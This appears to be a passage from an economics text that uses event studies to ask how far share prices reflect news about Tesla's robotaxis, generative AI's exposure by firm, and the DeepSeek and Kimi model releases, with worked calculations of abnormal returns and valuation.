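| July 11, 2024 | The unveiling slips by two months | −8.4% | −0.9% | +6.1% | +4.6% |
| October 11, 2024 | Tesla has shown the Cybercab | −8.8% | +0.6% | +10.8% | +9.6% |
| June 23, 2025 | Robotaxi rides have begun in Austin | +8.2% | +1.0% | – | – |
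| December 15, 2025 | Tesla is testing cars with nobody inside | +3.6% | −0.2% | – | – |
| September 3, 2026 | Cybercab launch day | more than +5% | – | – | – |
| September 4, 2026 | Reactions to the launch; a federal audit | nearly −6% | – | – | – |
| December 4, 2026 | The annual meeting took place the evening before | −3.3% | −1.4% | – | – |

### What the announcements revealed

Musk made the April 2024 promise about an hour after trading closed on a Friday, so investors responded the following Monday. He gave a date but said nothing about the software, and Deutsche Bank analysts quoted by Quartz warned that the promise did not mean the technology was ready. Tesla's shares had been falling that Friday because Reuters reported that the company had abandoned a planned $25,000 car. Musk denied the report, so some of Monday's rise may have been relief about the car.

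Three months later, Tesla postponed the unveiling from August to October. It wanted more prototypes and had told its designers to rework parts of the car, according to *Tesla walks back Robotaxi reveal, sending its stock plummeting* (Hull and Ludlow, 2024). The shares fell 8.4%. A fall is the right response to a delay, but this was a large one for a delay of two months. The shares had just risen for 11 days in a row, adding $257 billion to Tesla's value, and the fall erased just over a quarter of that gain.

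At the event, Tesla had 20 Cybercabs and 30 driverless Model Y cars on a film studio's lot, Sherwood News reported. Driving without serious mistakes on a closed lot is weak evidence of how the cars would drive on city streets, and Tesla gave no update on FSD, according to Sharma's *Tesla shares plunge as robotaxi fails to impress investors* (2024). Still, the event offered more good news about the technology than the promise that raised the shares in April. The shares probably fell because investors had expected even more. They had gained almost 70% since mid-April, largely in anticipation of the event, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Shares Sink After Musk’s Robotaxi Unveiling Disappoints* (2024).

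Tesla's robotaxis began carrying passengers on public roads in Austin in June 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Shares Jump Most in Two Months on Robotaxi Rollout* (2025) described a service limited to a small part of the city, with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car to monitor safety and riders whom Tesla had picked from friendly investors and influencers. Oninvest put the fleet at about 10 to 20 cars and mentioned reports that they broke traffic laws. Some rise in the share price makes sense because a long-delayed service had started, but the gain added about $85 billion to Tesla's value, or more than $4 billion per car, so investors must have been revising their forecasts for much later years.

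In December 2025 Musk confirmed that Tesla was testing cars in Austin with nobody inside. That was better evidence of capability than the June launch, because a robotaxi that needs an employee on board saves little over an ordinary taxi. Yet the shares rose less than half as much as they had after the launch. Investors may have already expected this step, or may have thought that tests without passengers proved little.

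The Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, went into service in Austin in September 2026. Tesla's shares rose more than 5% on launch day, before the evening event (Condon, 2026, *‘A Storm of Cybercabs’*). They fell to $354.08 the next day. *Federal regulators are investigating Musk’s new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch* (Condon, 2026) reported the fall alongside news of a federal audit of how Tesla had certified that the car met safety rules. Analysts were also disappointed that Tesla had neither livestreamed the event nor given new growth targets (Claims Journal, 2026, *Tesla’s Rollout of Cybercab Is Marred by Regulatory Probe*). Either the audit or the disappointment could explain the fall, and neither concerns how well the car drives.

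Tesla's annual meeting of December 3, 2026 began at 4 p.m. in New York, just as trading ended. *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (Liu Xi, 2026) reported that Musk hoped for approval of Full Self-Driving (FSD) in China and across the European Union that month, and that FSD had 1.7 million paying users. Tesla's shares fell the next day, but little of the fall can be attributed to the meeting because most technology shares fell too. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost 2.3%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4%* (2026).

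By then the robotaxi service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida. Cybercabs were running in Austin and Dallas, and Tesla planned to add them in Miami in December. The service is still much smaller than Waymo's. Just before the Cybercab launch, Tesla had 420 robotaxis in Texas, 45 of them Cybercabs, while Waymo had registered nearly 1,000 vehicles there. Some of Tesla's cars still carried a human monitor. Condon cites a count by the site RobotaxiTracker of more than 200 Teslas operating without one, against more than 4,000 Waymo cars in 14 cities.

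Tesla also planned to sell a few Cybercabs to private buyers in December, at $29,990 plus $299 a month for the driving software. But Tesla's staff have to move stuck cars remotely, and the company hasn't finished the software that would let owners move them, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Besides the audit, federal regulators are investigating crashes in fog and sun glare, Teslas running red lights, and crashes that the company failed to report promptly.

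### How large a move must be to stand out

Tesla's shares also move a lot on ordinary days, and press reports give a rough idea of how much. The 8.4% fall in July 2024 was the largest since January, so a fall of that size came about once in 115 trading days. If daily moves follow a bell curve, a fall that rare is about 2.4 standard deviations below the average, which makes one standard deviation about 3.5 percentage points. The same method gives about 4 points for the June 2025 rise, the largest in two months, and about 2.5 points for a 4.6% fall on the morning after the Cybercab launch, the largest in six weeks.

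Part of this movement comes from the market as a whole. If the market's daily standard deviation is 1 point and Tesla's beta is 2, the part specific to Tesla in July 2024 was

√(3.5² − 2²) ≈ 2.9 points

That is close to the 3 points in the earlier example, so the threshold for a one-day abnormal return is again about 5.9 points. With the other two estimates, the threshold is roughly 3 points in a calm period and 7 in a turbulent one.

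On three of the days in the table, the abnormal return clearly exceeded 5.9 points in either direction. With a beta of 1, it was −7.5% for the postponement, −9.4% for the Cybercab event and +7.2% for the Austin launch. With a beta of 2, it was −6.6%, −10.0% and +6.2%. The returns for the April 2024 promise (+4.9%), the annual meeting (−1.9%) and the tests with nobody in the car (+3.8%) were too small, although the last would be large enough in a calm period. The two moves in September 2026 are so close to 5.9 points that whether they exceed it depends on how the market moved.

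Chance alone would rarely produce three such moves in eight days, but these eight days are not a random sample. The July 2024 delay, for example, is well known partly because the shares fell so far. A proper event study would list every self-driving announcement, including the dull ones, before looking at any prices, and then average the price responses.

Tesla's shares have moved more on other days. Since July 2026 they have fallen 15% after weak quarterly results, 10.4% when the SpaceX talks ended, and nearly 11% on November 5. EconoTimes' *Tesla Closes at $343.69 After Losing $41.50 on Thursday* (2026) gave no reason for the November 5 fall. So self-driving news can move Tesla's shares a lot, but a large move is poor evidence that the technology has changed.

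### What Uber and Lyft add

Shares in Uber and Lyft, the two big US ride-hailing companies, help to show why Tesla's share price moved. News that Tesla's robotaxis are further off should lower Tesla's shares and raise Uber's and Lyft's, because cheap driverless rides would take customers from both companies. Weak car sales or a new controversy around Musk should also lower Tesla's shares, but with roughly no effect on the other two.

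Uber's and Lyft's shares jumped on both of Tesla's bad days in 2024. Uber's shares move about 2% on a typical day, so their 10.8% rise after the Cybercab event almost certainly had a specific cause, and disappointing Tesla car sales would not plausibly explain it. Part of the rise reversed earlier losses. NBC10 Boston reported that Uber's shares had slumped in early August and mid-September as investors anticipated the event.

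Tesla's rise in April 2024 could have been a response to Musk's robotaxi plans or to his denial about the $25,000 car. Ride-hailing shares help separate the two. Fortune (2024) reported that the robotaxi plans sent Uber's shares tumbling that month, which the denial would not have done. In late May 2025, Uber and Lyft each fell about 4% on the day Musk said that the Austin launch was ahead of schedule, Sherwood News reported.

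This comparison doesn't work when the ride-hailing companies have news of their own. On April 15, 2026, Tesla, Uber and Lyft were all up about 7%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Uber and Lyft Gain 7% as Bold Bets on Robotaxis and Buybacks* (2026) credited both general enthusiasm for robotaxis and share buybacks. Investors may have become more hopeful about driverless cars in general, or the companies may have had separate good news on the same day.

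Good news about self-driving technology can be bad for Tesla. In January 2026 Nvidia announced a self-driving platform that other carmakers can use. During trading, Uber rose more than 5.6% and Lyft more than 3.7%, while Tesla fell 2.8%, according to GMT8 Press' *US Stock Market Move*. Tesla's fall was within its usual range, but it makes sense, because if any carmaker can buy the software, driverless taxis become more likely and Tesla's share of the profits becomes smaller. Someone who read Tesla's share price as a forecast of self-driving capability would have wrongly concluded that day that the technology's prospects had worsened.

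### Earnings, politics and the SpaceX merger

Tesla published quarterly results 13 days after its October 2024 Cybercab event. Seipel (2024) reported that the shares rose more than 9% in after-hours trading, and they closed 22% higher the next day. A researcher measuring whether the shares kept drifting after the Cybercab event would have to stop before the results were published.

Musk's politics directly affect Tesla's car business. Condon describes protests at Tesla showrooms and boycotts in several countries after Musk ran the Trump administration's cost-cutting campaign in 2025. Tesla's shares fell 14% on June 5 of that year as Musk and President Trump quarrelled in public. The robotaxi launch came less than three weeks later, so some of the rise on June 23 may have been a recovery from that fall.

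Politics also affects self-driving, because the federal government sets the rules for vehicles. Shortly before the Cybercab event, Trump, then a candidate, said he would stop autonomous vehicles from operating on American roads, although Bloomberg found it unclear whether he meant only Chinese ones. Tesla's shares rose 15% the day after he won the election with Musk's support. Hopes of easier rules for robotaxis probably explain some of that rise, but the price doesn't show how much.

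From October 2026 the possible merger with SpaceX made Tesla's price harder still to interpret. Musk described a deal paid for entirely in shares, and Sriram and Roy put the value of the combined company at about $3.5 trillion. Tesla was worth $1.68 trillion on the day of the annual meeting, so its shareholders might have expected to own about 48% of the new company. They would then have received only 48 cents of each extra dollar that robotaxis turned out to be worth. If investors thought that the merger had a 50% chance, a dollar of good robotaxi news was worth about

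0.50 × $1 + 0.50 × $0.48 = $0.74

to Tesla's shareholders. The merger talks could therefore have made the shares about a quarter less responsive to self-driving news, while making them sensitive to news about rockets. The true effect may have been smaller, because the companies had not agreed on terms, and good news about robotaxis could have won Tesla's shareholders a larger stake.

A longer measurement window can pick up news unrelated to self-driving, as the end of the merger talks shows. At the annual meeting, Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, said the negotiations were making progress. The talks ended four days later because the committees negotiating for the two companies could not agree on valuation and other terms, according to *Tesla, SpaceX end talks to combine companies over core disagreement* (Betz, 2026). Tesla's shares lost 13.3% between the close on December 3 and the close on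 December 7, while the S&P 500 lost 2.4%. A researcher using a two-day window would find an abnormal return of about −11% after a meeting full of robotaxi news, but most of it would be due to the failed merger talks.

### What a one-year delay should cost

In 2019 Musk told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road by 2020. Some of his later target dates have been more accurate.

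| Promise | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2019: more than a million robotaxis | 2020 | 420 in Texas in September 2026 |
| April 2024: a robotaxi unveiling | August 8, 2024 | October 10, 2024 |
| October 2024: owners in Texas and California can stop supervising FSD | 2025 | Still only a plan in September 2026 |
| October 2024: Cybercab production | before 2027 | In service since September 2026 |
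| January 2026: FSD approval in Europe and China | February 2026 | Musk now hopes for December 2026 |

If investors discount profits at 10% a year, delaying them all by a year divides their present value by 1.10, a loss of 9.1%. Suppose a share is worth $100, of which $80 comes from self-driving products. A surprise one-year delay in the profits from those products would reduce the $80 to $72.73 and the share to $92.73, a fall of 7.3%. At Tesla's price of $368, that would be about $27 a share, or $106 billion for the whole company, which is large enough to stand out from the usual daily movement.

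The reaction is smaller if investors expected the delay. If they saw a 50% chance of a one-year delay, the share in the example trades at $96.36 before the announcement instead of $100. News of a delay then lowers the price by 3.8%, and a launch on schedule raises it by the same percentage.

| Chance of a delay, according to investors | Price before the news | Change if delayed | Change if on time |
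|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100.00 | −7.3% | 0.0% |
| 50% | $96.36 | −3.8% | +3.8% |
| 75% | $94.55 | −1.9% | +5.8% |
| 90% | $93.45 | −0.8% | +7.0% |

Investors also tend to learn of delays gradually. If they realise over a year of about 250 trading days that a product will be a year late, the 7.3% loss averages 0.03% a day. No event study could detect a daily fall that small, although shareholders lose as much as they would in a sudden one.

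The long-run share price does not show the effect of the delays either. At a discount rate of 10%, six surprise delays of a year each would have cut the part of Tesla's value that depends on self-driving by 1 − 1/1.10⁶, or 44%. But Tesla's shares, adjusted for splits, have risen from about $17.50 in April 2019 to $368. They rose about eightfold in 2020, the year the million robotaxis were due, when Tesla also earned its first annual profit. Growth in the car business and investors' rising hopes for other products would have hidden the effect of any delay.

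### Did investors discount the promises or neglect the evidence?

Small reactions to missed deadlines could mean that investors had expected the delays, as the semi-strong form implies, or that they weren't paying much attention to evidence about the technology.

The Austin launch in June 2025 fits the view that investors had discounted Musk's promises. Tesla's abnormal return was 7.2%, close to what the example gives for an on-time launch when investors had seen a 90% chance of a one-year delay. After so many missed dates, even a tiny service with monitors on board gave investors a reason to raise their forecasts.

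The share price fall in July 2024 is harder to reconcile with that view. People who knew Musk's record should have half expected a two-month delay. At a discount rate of 10% a year, even a completely unexpected delay of that length would have cut the affected value by 1.6% and the company's value by 1.3%, assuming the same 80% share. The abnormal fall of 7.5% would fit a surprise delay of a full year, or a drop in the chance of success from 50% to about 45%. Perhaps investors took the redesign as a sign that the whole project was in trouble. But some had probably bought the shares for the excitement around the event, hoping to sell at a higher price, and the postponement would have mattered a great deal to them. Before the October event some analysts predicted that traders would "sell the news", as McKenna (2024) reported in *Elon Musk’s robotaxi event proves a flop, driving Tesla shares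 down 7%*.

What happened after the four rises also suggests that investors may have overreacted to publicity:

| Day of the rise | Close before | Close on the day | Later close |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 8, 2024 | $165 | $173 | $142 (April 22) |
| June 23, 2025 | $322 | $349 | $324 (June 27) |
| December 15, 2025 | $459 | $475 | $450 (December 31) |
| September 3, 2026 | about $357 | about $376 | $354 (September 4) |

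The shares lost all or nearly all of the gain within about two weeks each time. If that happened reliably, a trader could profit by selling after each announcement, and the semi-strong form would be false for these shares. But four cases are too few to establish that, especially since the dates in the last column were not fixed in advance. With a daily standard deviation of 3 percentage points, Tesla's abnormal return over ten trading days has a standard deviation of about 9.5 points, so the shares commonly lose a gain of 4% or 5% in that time. Other news also came out in these periods. Tesla announced large layoffs and cut prices in April 2024, and the federal audit came the day after the Cybercab launch.

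Evidence released without a staged event would make a better test. Morgan Stanley's estimate of the robotaxis' weekly autonomous mileage rose almost thirteenfold between early July and October 2026, while Tesla's shares fell from $391 in mid-July to $362 in mid-October. Investors may have expected the growth, in which case it gave them no reason to pay more. If they had overlooked it, the shares should rise when a newspaper reports figures that were already public. A researcher could check by comparing how Tesla's shares move when crash reports or vehicle registrations first appear in a government database and when the press later reports the same numbers.

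## Do share prices distinguish the companies that AI will help from those it will harm?

Tesla's shares react to politics, car sales and merger talks as well as to self-driving news, so one company's share price rarely shows how investors judged a particular AI event. Comparing many companies after the same event can show more. If the shares of companies with a certain trait outperform those of companies without it, and nothing else that week affected the two groups differently, the AI news is the likely cause.

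Averaging also removes much of the noise. The 5.9-point threshold for a single share falls to about 0.4 points for the difference between the average returns of two groups of 500 similar shares, if the shares' abnormal returns are unrelated. In practice, they are often related. If one group is mostly software companies and the other mostly restaurants, a change in interest rates can cause a difference between their average returns that has nothing to do with AI.

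Such comparisons measure only relative gains. News that made every company 10% more valuable would leave no gap between the groups.

### Scoring companies by what their workers do

The best-known comparison of this kind concerns ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) asked whether investors favoured companies whose employees do work that such a chatbot could speed up. AI exposure means how strongly a company's business or share price depends on AI, though the measure varies by study. In this paper, it is roughly the proportion of a company's work that ChatGPT and similar tools could help with.

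The researchers started from O*NET, a US database that describes 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations. They had an OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, give each task one of three scores:

- 1 if ChatGPT would cut the time needed by at least half without lowering quality (14% of tasks)
- 0.5 if that would take extra software built on such a model (22%)
- 0 otherwise

An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks. If an occupation has 20 tasks, of which four score 1, six score 0.5 and the rest score 0, its exposure is (4 + 3)/20, or 35%. White-collar occupations averaged 40%, compared with 9% for blue-collar and service occupations. A company's exposure is the average across its employees, based on job titles in LinkedIn and other public profiles. Across 2,518 listed US companies, the mean was 35% and the standard deviation was about 8 percentage points.

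IBM had the highest score among the largest US companies, and the manufacturer 3M was also near the top. Starbucks, Walmart and Tesla were near the bottom. Tesla scored low because it employs many factory workers. The measure does not account for what a company sells, so it leaves out Tesla's robotaxis.

### The two weeks after ChatGPT

Eisfeldt and colleagues sorted the shares into five groups by exposure on the day before the release, weighting each share by its company's market value. They then compared the most exposed fifth with the least exposed fifth over 11 trading days, ending on December 14. The most exposed group's abnormal return was 0.44 percentage points a day higher, or

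11 × 0.44 ≈ 4.8 points

in total. The daily gap was 4.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Adjusting for company size and other traits that tend to predict returns reduced it to 0.35 points a day.

The researchers tested whether the exposed companies gained more simply because they sell AI or build it into their products. The gap remained when they compared companies only within the same industry and when they left out the information and professional services sectors. They also accounted for four measures of how much AI mattered to a company's products. Three of the four predicted gains too, but workforce exposure kept most of its effect. A company whose workforce was one standard deviation more exposed gained 1.7 percentage points more over the period, or 1.4 points once all four measures were included.

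Interest rates are harder to rule out as a cause. On the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell signalled smaller rate rises, and the Nasdaq Composite rose 4.4%. Lower expected rates help companies whose profits lie far in the future, and many of those employ mostly office workers. The adjustments for the market and for company traits should remove some of this effect, but perhaps not all. The researchers found no significant gap just before or just after the two weeks, so a long-running trend is unlikely to be the cause, but this doesn't rule out a one-off piece of news on the first day.

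The gap also opened gradually. In the first version of their paper, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) wrote that the information seemed to take some time to enter prices, and reported a cumulative gap of over 9% by the end of March 2023. A predictable drift would contradict the semi-strong form, but new information kept arriving. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days and 100 million in two months, and OpenAI released a better model, GPT-4, in mid-March. Traders also couldn't have used these particular scores in December 2022, because OpenAI didn't offer GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers until March 2023.

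### Why data and core tasks mattered

Workforce exposure raised share prices more at companies with a lot of data. This held whether the researchers measured data assets by how companies described their business in annual reports or by the share of their staff in data management jobs. A company with years of customer service conversations, for example, can train a chatbot on them, and a new competitor can't. This may be why investors expected established companies to keep some of the savings instead of losing them to competitors. But companies with a lot of data may simply be better at adopting software, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

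AI can raise profits by replacing workers or by making them more productive. To distinguish these effects, Eisfeldt and colleagues separated an occupation's core tasks from its supplemental ones. Correcting errors is a core task for a proofreader, while writing maintenance manuals is a supplemental task for an architect. They reasoned that AI is more likely to replace people whose core tasks it can do. Core-task exposure had a 75% larger effect on share prices than overall exposure did. Job postings for an occupation also fell by 8% for each standard deviation of its exposure. They conclude that investors were mainly pricing in savings from replacing labour.

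### The sell-off of early 2026

Just over three years later, investors were worrying that customers of companies selling software and office services would use AI to do the work themselves. AI agents, which use other software to carry out multi-step tasks, increased this worry, particularly Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic.

The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* reports that software shares fell to a third below their peak of the previous year, while the S&P 500 stood almost exactly where it had at the end of 2025. Investors were moving money between companies more than they were leaving the stock market. The news aggregator Briefly reported that shares linked to wealth management, insurance broking, tax preparation, accounting, professional data, legal research, trucking and logistics also sold off. Some of the news that unsettled markets came from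 outside AI companies. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, mentions a viral blog post predicting that AI would become a general substitute for cognitive work.

IBM's shares fell 13% on February 23, their steepest daily drop since 2000, after Anthropic said that its AI could modernise COBOL, a decades-old programming language. Many banks and insurers still run their core systems on COBOL, often on IBM mainframes, and replacing it has been slow and expensive.

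IBM had ranked first for workforce exposure in the ChatGPT study, where high exposure went with gains. The two results are compatible because AI affects IBM in two ways. AI that does programmers' work cuts IBM's costs, but it also lets IBM's customers manage with less help from IBM. The task scores don't distinguish these effects, since a programmer does much the same tasks whether the code is for an employer or a paying client. Predicting which companies will lose therefore requires knowing who pays for the exposed work.

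A share can fall by a third without investors expecting an immediate drop in profits. Suppose that a software company's shareholders require a return of 9% a year and had expected its payouts to grow by 5% a year. If they now expect 3%, the denominator in the formula P = D/(r − g) rises from 4% to 6% and the share loses a third of its value, even though next year's payout is the same. The same fall would make sense if investors saw a one-in-three chance that AI would make the company worthless, or if they expected the company to keep every customer but at lower prices. A company with revenue of $100 and costs of $75 loses a third of its profit if it has to cut its prices by 8.3%.

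### A study of "agentic capability shocks"

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) reports an event study of the COBOL episode covering 31 companies. Eight were vendors that earn money from old systems or from modernising them, including IBM, Accenture and Oracle. Sixteen were banks, insurers and payment companies that use such systems. The other seven were large software and infrastructure companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce, and their average return was used as the benchmark instead of the whole market's.

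Gong defines an agentic capability shock as a public disclosure that changes what investors believe AI agents can do. The table shows average abnormal returns over the three trading days from the day before each date to the day after.

| Date | Event | Vendors | Financial companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 27 | Anthropic webinar on Claude Code for service companies | −2.2% | −1.0% |
| February 24 | The day after IBM's 13% fall | −6.4% | −2.6% |
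| March 5 | Anthropic report on AI and jobs | 0.0% | −3.1% |

Vendors lost the most in February, as one would expect if AI threatened their revenue. Almost all of that loss came on February 23, and their abnormal return over February 24 and 25 was −0.9%. Prices therefore adjusted quickly once investors were paying attention, but a window that opens on February 24 misses most of the effect. IBM alone accounts for a good part of the loss, since a 13% fall in one of eight shares lowers the group's average return by 1.6 percentage points.

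Gong also scored each company by how often its filings mentioned terms such as "COBOL" and "mainframe". The score did not reliably predict which shares fell. Whether a company was a vendor was a somewhat better predictor. With the score and sector held constant, vendors lost 2.6 points more than other companies, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

The fall in the financial companies' shares is puzzling, because cheaper modernisation should help a bank that has to maintain old systems. Gong suggests that investors were worried about the cost of reorganising, but the choice of benchmark may explain the fall instead. The benchmark contains no banks, so the effect of any other news about banks in those days would also appear as an abnormal return. It does contain software companies, which investors also feared AI would harm, so the vendors' loss relative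 to the whole market may have been larger than the table shows. Gong calls the application illustrative and does not present it as a test of the paper's wider theory of AI agents in finance.

It is also unclear how much investors learned in February. Anthropic had held a webinar on using Claude Code to modernise financial companies' old systems in August 2025, six months before IBM's fall. If the semi-strong form holds, IBM's price should already have reflected that public claim. Investors may have doubted it until better tools and wider use made it believable, or they may have overlooked it until the news coverage in February. Studying the price reaction can't show which explanation is right, because both predict a sudden fall.

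### Working back from prices to programmers' productivity

These studies show which shares moved, but not how capable investors think AI will become. *The macroeconomic effect of AI* (Blumenfeld, Hazell, Lian and Schaab, 2026) addresses part of that question. According to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026), Blumenfeld and colleagues use how companies' shares move with an index of AI shares to measure the gain in software engineering productivity that investors expect.

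An invented example shows how an inference of this kind can work:

1. Estimate how strongly each company's shares move with the AI index, after allowing for the market. Suppose that when the index gains 1%, companies that spend heavily on software engineers gain 0.12% more than companies that spend little.
2. Multiply by the rise in the index. If it has gained 50% relative to the market, the heavy spenders have gained 0.12 × 50% = 6% on the others.
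3. Compare that with what the companies spend on engineers. If the present value of all future engineering pay is 40% of market value at the heavy spenders and 10% at the others, the difference is 30%. Investors must then expect AI to save 6/30 = 20% of engineering costs.
4. Turn the saving into productivity. Producing the same software for 80% of the cost means 1/0.80 = 1.25 times as much output per dollar, a gain of 25%.

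The third step assumes that companies keep everything they save. If competition forces them to pass half the saving on to customers, the same share prices imply a saving of 40% and a productivity gain of 67%. The second step assumes that the index rose because investors expected more from AI in general, but it may have risen because of demand for chips. Cheaper programming also lowers software companies' costs but makes it easier to compete with them, so their shares could fall because programmers had become much more productive.

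The result also depends on what counts as output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Successive AI tools together raised the number of code changes that developers submitted by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and software releases by 30%. If a company needs the same number of releases as before, a 30% gain saves it about 23% of the cost per release. An investor who took the 180% figure as the gain in useful output would expect a saving of 64%. Investors who agree about what the tools can do could therefore still value them differently, depending on which measure of output they use.

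### Capability, adoption and competition in one price

The same difficulty affects every study in this section. What a company gains from AI depends on how much of its work AI can do more cheaply, how much cheaper that work becomes, how widely the company uses AI, how much of the saving it keeps, and what it loses to new competitors. The table shows four sets of beliefs about a company whose future labour costs have a present value equal to its market value. AI can help with 40% of the company's work.

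| Cost reduction on that work | Adoption | Share of saving kept | Value lost to competitors | Effect on share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 80% | none | +4% |
| 50% | 100% | 20% | none | +4% |
| 12.5% | 100% | 80% | none | +4% |
| 50% | 100% | 80% | 12% | +4% |

The technology in the third row is much weaker than in the others, but the price reaction is the same. If the company in the second row kept none of the saving, all the benefit would go to customers, and the technology would transform the company's work without changing its share price.

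Surveys suggest that limited adoption explains much of the gap between what AI can do and what companies gain from it. If the average company in the ChatGPT study did the exposed 35% of its work in half the time, it would need 17.5% fewer hours, so output per hour would rise by about 21%. The finance chiefs surveyed for the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix* attributed an average labour productivity gain of 1.8% to AI in 2025 and expected 3.0% in 2026. The comparison is rough, because half of the companies surveyed had 118 employees or fewer, while the share price studies cover listed companies. But the gap is large enough that a company's share price could rise on faster adoption alone, even if the technology did not change.

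### Did later earnings bear out the sorting?

Analysts' earnings forecasts give a partial check on how share prices reacted to ChatGPT. In the six months after the release, analysts raised their forecasts of 2023 earnings by about 2.6% more for a company one standard deviation more exposed than another. They also raised their long-term growth forecasts, although the changes for 2024 and 2025 were too imprecise to be statistically significant. Eisfeldt and colleagues calculate that these revisions would justify a 6.7% rise in value, about four times the 1.7% rise in share prices.

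Actual profits moved the same way. Through the third quarter of 2024, each standard deviation of exposure was associated with an increase in quarterly gross profit equal to 0.13% of a company's assets. That comes to 0.52% a year, or about 0.41% after tax at 21%. It would add about 5% to the company's value if the gain were permanent, shareholders discounted it at 4 percentage points more than its growth rate, and the company were worth twice its assets. On this evidence, investors in December 2022 picked the right companies and, if anything, reacted too little.

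Whether AI caused the extra profit is less certain. Exposed companies earned more without selling significantly more, a pattern that Dessaint (2025) questioned in a discussion of the paper. The pattern is consistent with savings on labour, but many technology companies, which tend to score high on exposure, also cut staff in 2023 because they had hired too many people during the pandemic. Gross profit also leaves out most administrative and selling costs, so it misses much of what a company would save on accountants, lawyers and marketing staff.

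Fortune (2026) reported in February that an economist had found no sign of AI yet in profit margins or earnings forecasts at S&P 500 companies outside the "Magnificent 7", the seven largest technology companies. The two findings can both be true, because exposed companies can gain on unexposed ones while the average margin hardly moves, particularly when the gains are small.

Employment figures support the labour-saving explanation less well. Programmers were among the most exposed workers in the ChatGPT study, but Bessen found in March 2026 that the number of software developers in the United States had reached a record after three years of AI use. If cheaper programming leads companies to order much more software, they can employ more developers and still benefit from AI. This extra demand would also reduce the harm to software vendors, though their profits could still fall if customers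 did more of the work in-house.

The original task scores are only weakly related to more recent share price movements. Borri and colleagues estimated how strongly the shares of each occupation's employers moved with growth in AI use between 2024 and 2026. Across 602 occupations, the scores from the ChatGPT study explained about 0.1% of the variation in this exposure. Exposure was more positive for employers of people who do a lot of communicating and persuading, and more negative for employers of people who do analytical work. A company that employs many analysts often sells analysis, so as AI improved, investors may have come to give more weight to the sales it could lose than to the money it could save on staff.

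## How fast and how well did investors read the DeepSeek and Kimi releases?

The semi-strong form implies that share prices respond quickly to public news and that the response is right on average. Two releases of Chinese AI models can be used to check both claims. DeepSeek, a laboratory affiliated with a hedge fund, released R1 on January 20, 2025. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Both models were close to the best American models of their day, and both were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run their trained parameters. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares how markets moved around the two releases.

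### What investors could have known, and when

DeepSeek published its most famous number more than three weeks before it released R1. In a technical report dated December 27, 2024, the company put the cost of training V3, the model on which it built R1, at $5.576 million. That figure covers chip rental (2.788 million hours at $2 an hour) but not earlier research and test runs. Estimates of the computing cost of American frontier models, those among the most capable at their release, ranged from $79 million for GPT-4 to $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

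The dates in this table come from Taboga and from Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 27, 2024 | DeepSeek reports V3's training cost |
| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 with its test scores and prices, on a US market holiday |
| January 26 | DeepSeek's app becomes the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store |
| January 27 | Nvidia's shares fall 17.0% |
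| January 28 | US Google searches for "DeepSeek" peak |
| September 2025 | *Nature* reports that a late stage of R1's training cost about $294,000 |

These dates support the criticism that the market was slow to react to public information. If V3's cost was a reason to sell chip shares, investors already had that reason in December, and Nvidia's shareholders ignored it for a month. R1's low price was also public on January 20. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of output (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, the closest competitor on reasoning tasks. Four trading days then passed without a comparable fall.

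The reply is that the December figure meant little by itself, because a cheap model that is worse than the best ones doesn't show that anyone can train the best ones cheaply. R1 supplied that evidence by roughly matching OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. But the first scores came from DeepSeek, and outsiders needed time to test the model. According to Taboga, prices moved after third-party analyses and adoption figures had circulated.

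This reply works well for the weeks before January 20 and less well for the week after. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) reports that machine learning specialists took an interest in R1 immediately and that public attention peaked a week later. If investors had learned steadily from the specialists, Nvidia's shares should have slid over several days instead of losing 17% in one. The main news of the weekend was that DeepSeek's app had topped the download chart, which is weak evidence of how many chips a model needs. It seems more likely that many investors noticed R1 at the same time.

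Even so, it would have been hard to profit from investors' slowness. Borri and colleagues compiled 29 release dates for frontier models from five companies, and a trader would have had to pick out R1 from the others in advance. Their calendar lists R1 twice, on its release date of January 20 and on January 27 as the date of "market recognition". A researcher who measured only the three days around the release would have missed the fall.

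### A faster reaction to Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 in the early hours of July 17 in China (still July 16 in the United States). Hong Kong's stock exchange opened a few hours later, and investors sold shares in two of Moonshot's Chinese competitors. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, closed 28.5% lower and MiniMax 15.6% lower, according to TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026).

This quick reaction weakens the argument that investors were slow to react in 2025 because they needed a week to check DeepSeek's claims. They sold Zhipu within hours of K3's release, before anyone outside Moonshot could download the model. Moonshot planned to publish the weights on July 27, and Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably K3 worked. Perhaps investors had learned from R1 to take Chinese models seriously.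 They also had more suitable shares to sell, since neither Zhipu nor MiniMax was listed in January 2025.

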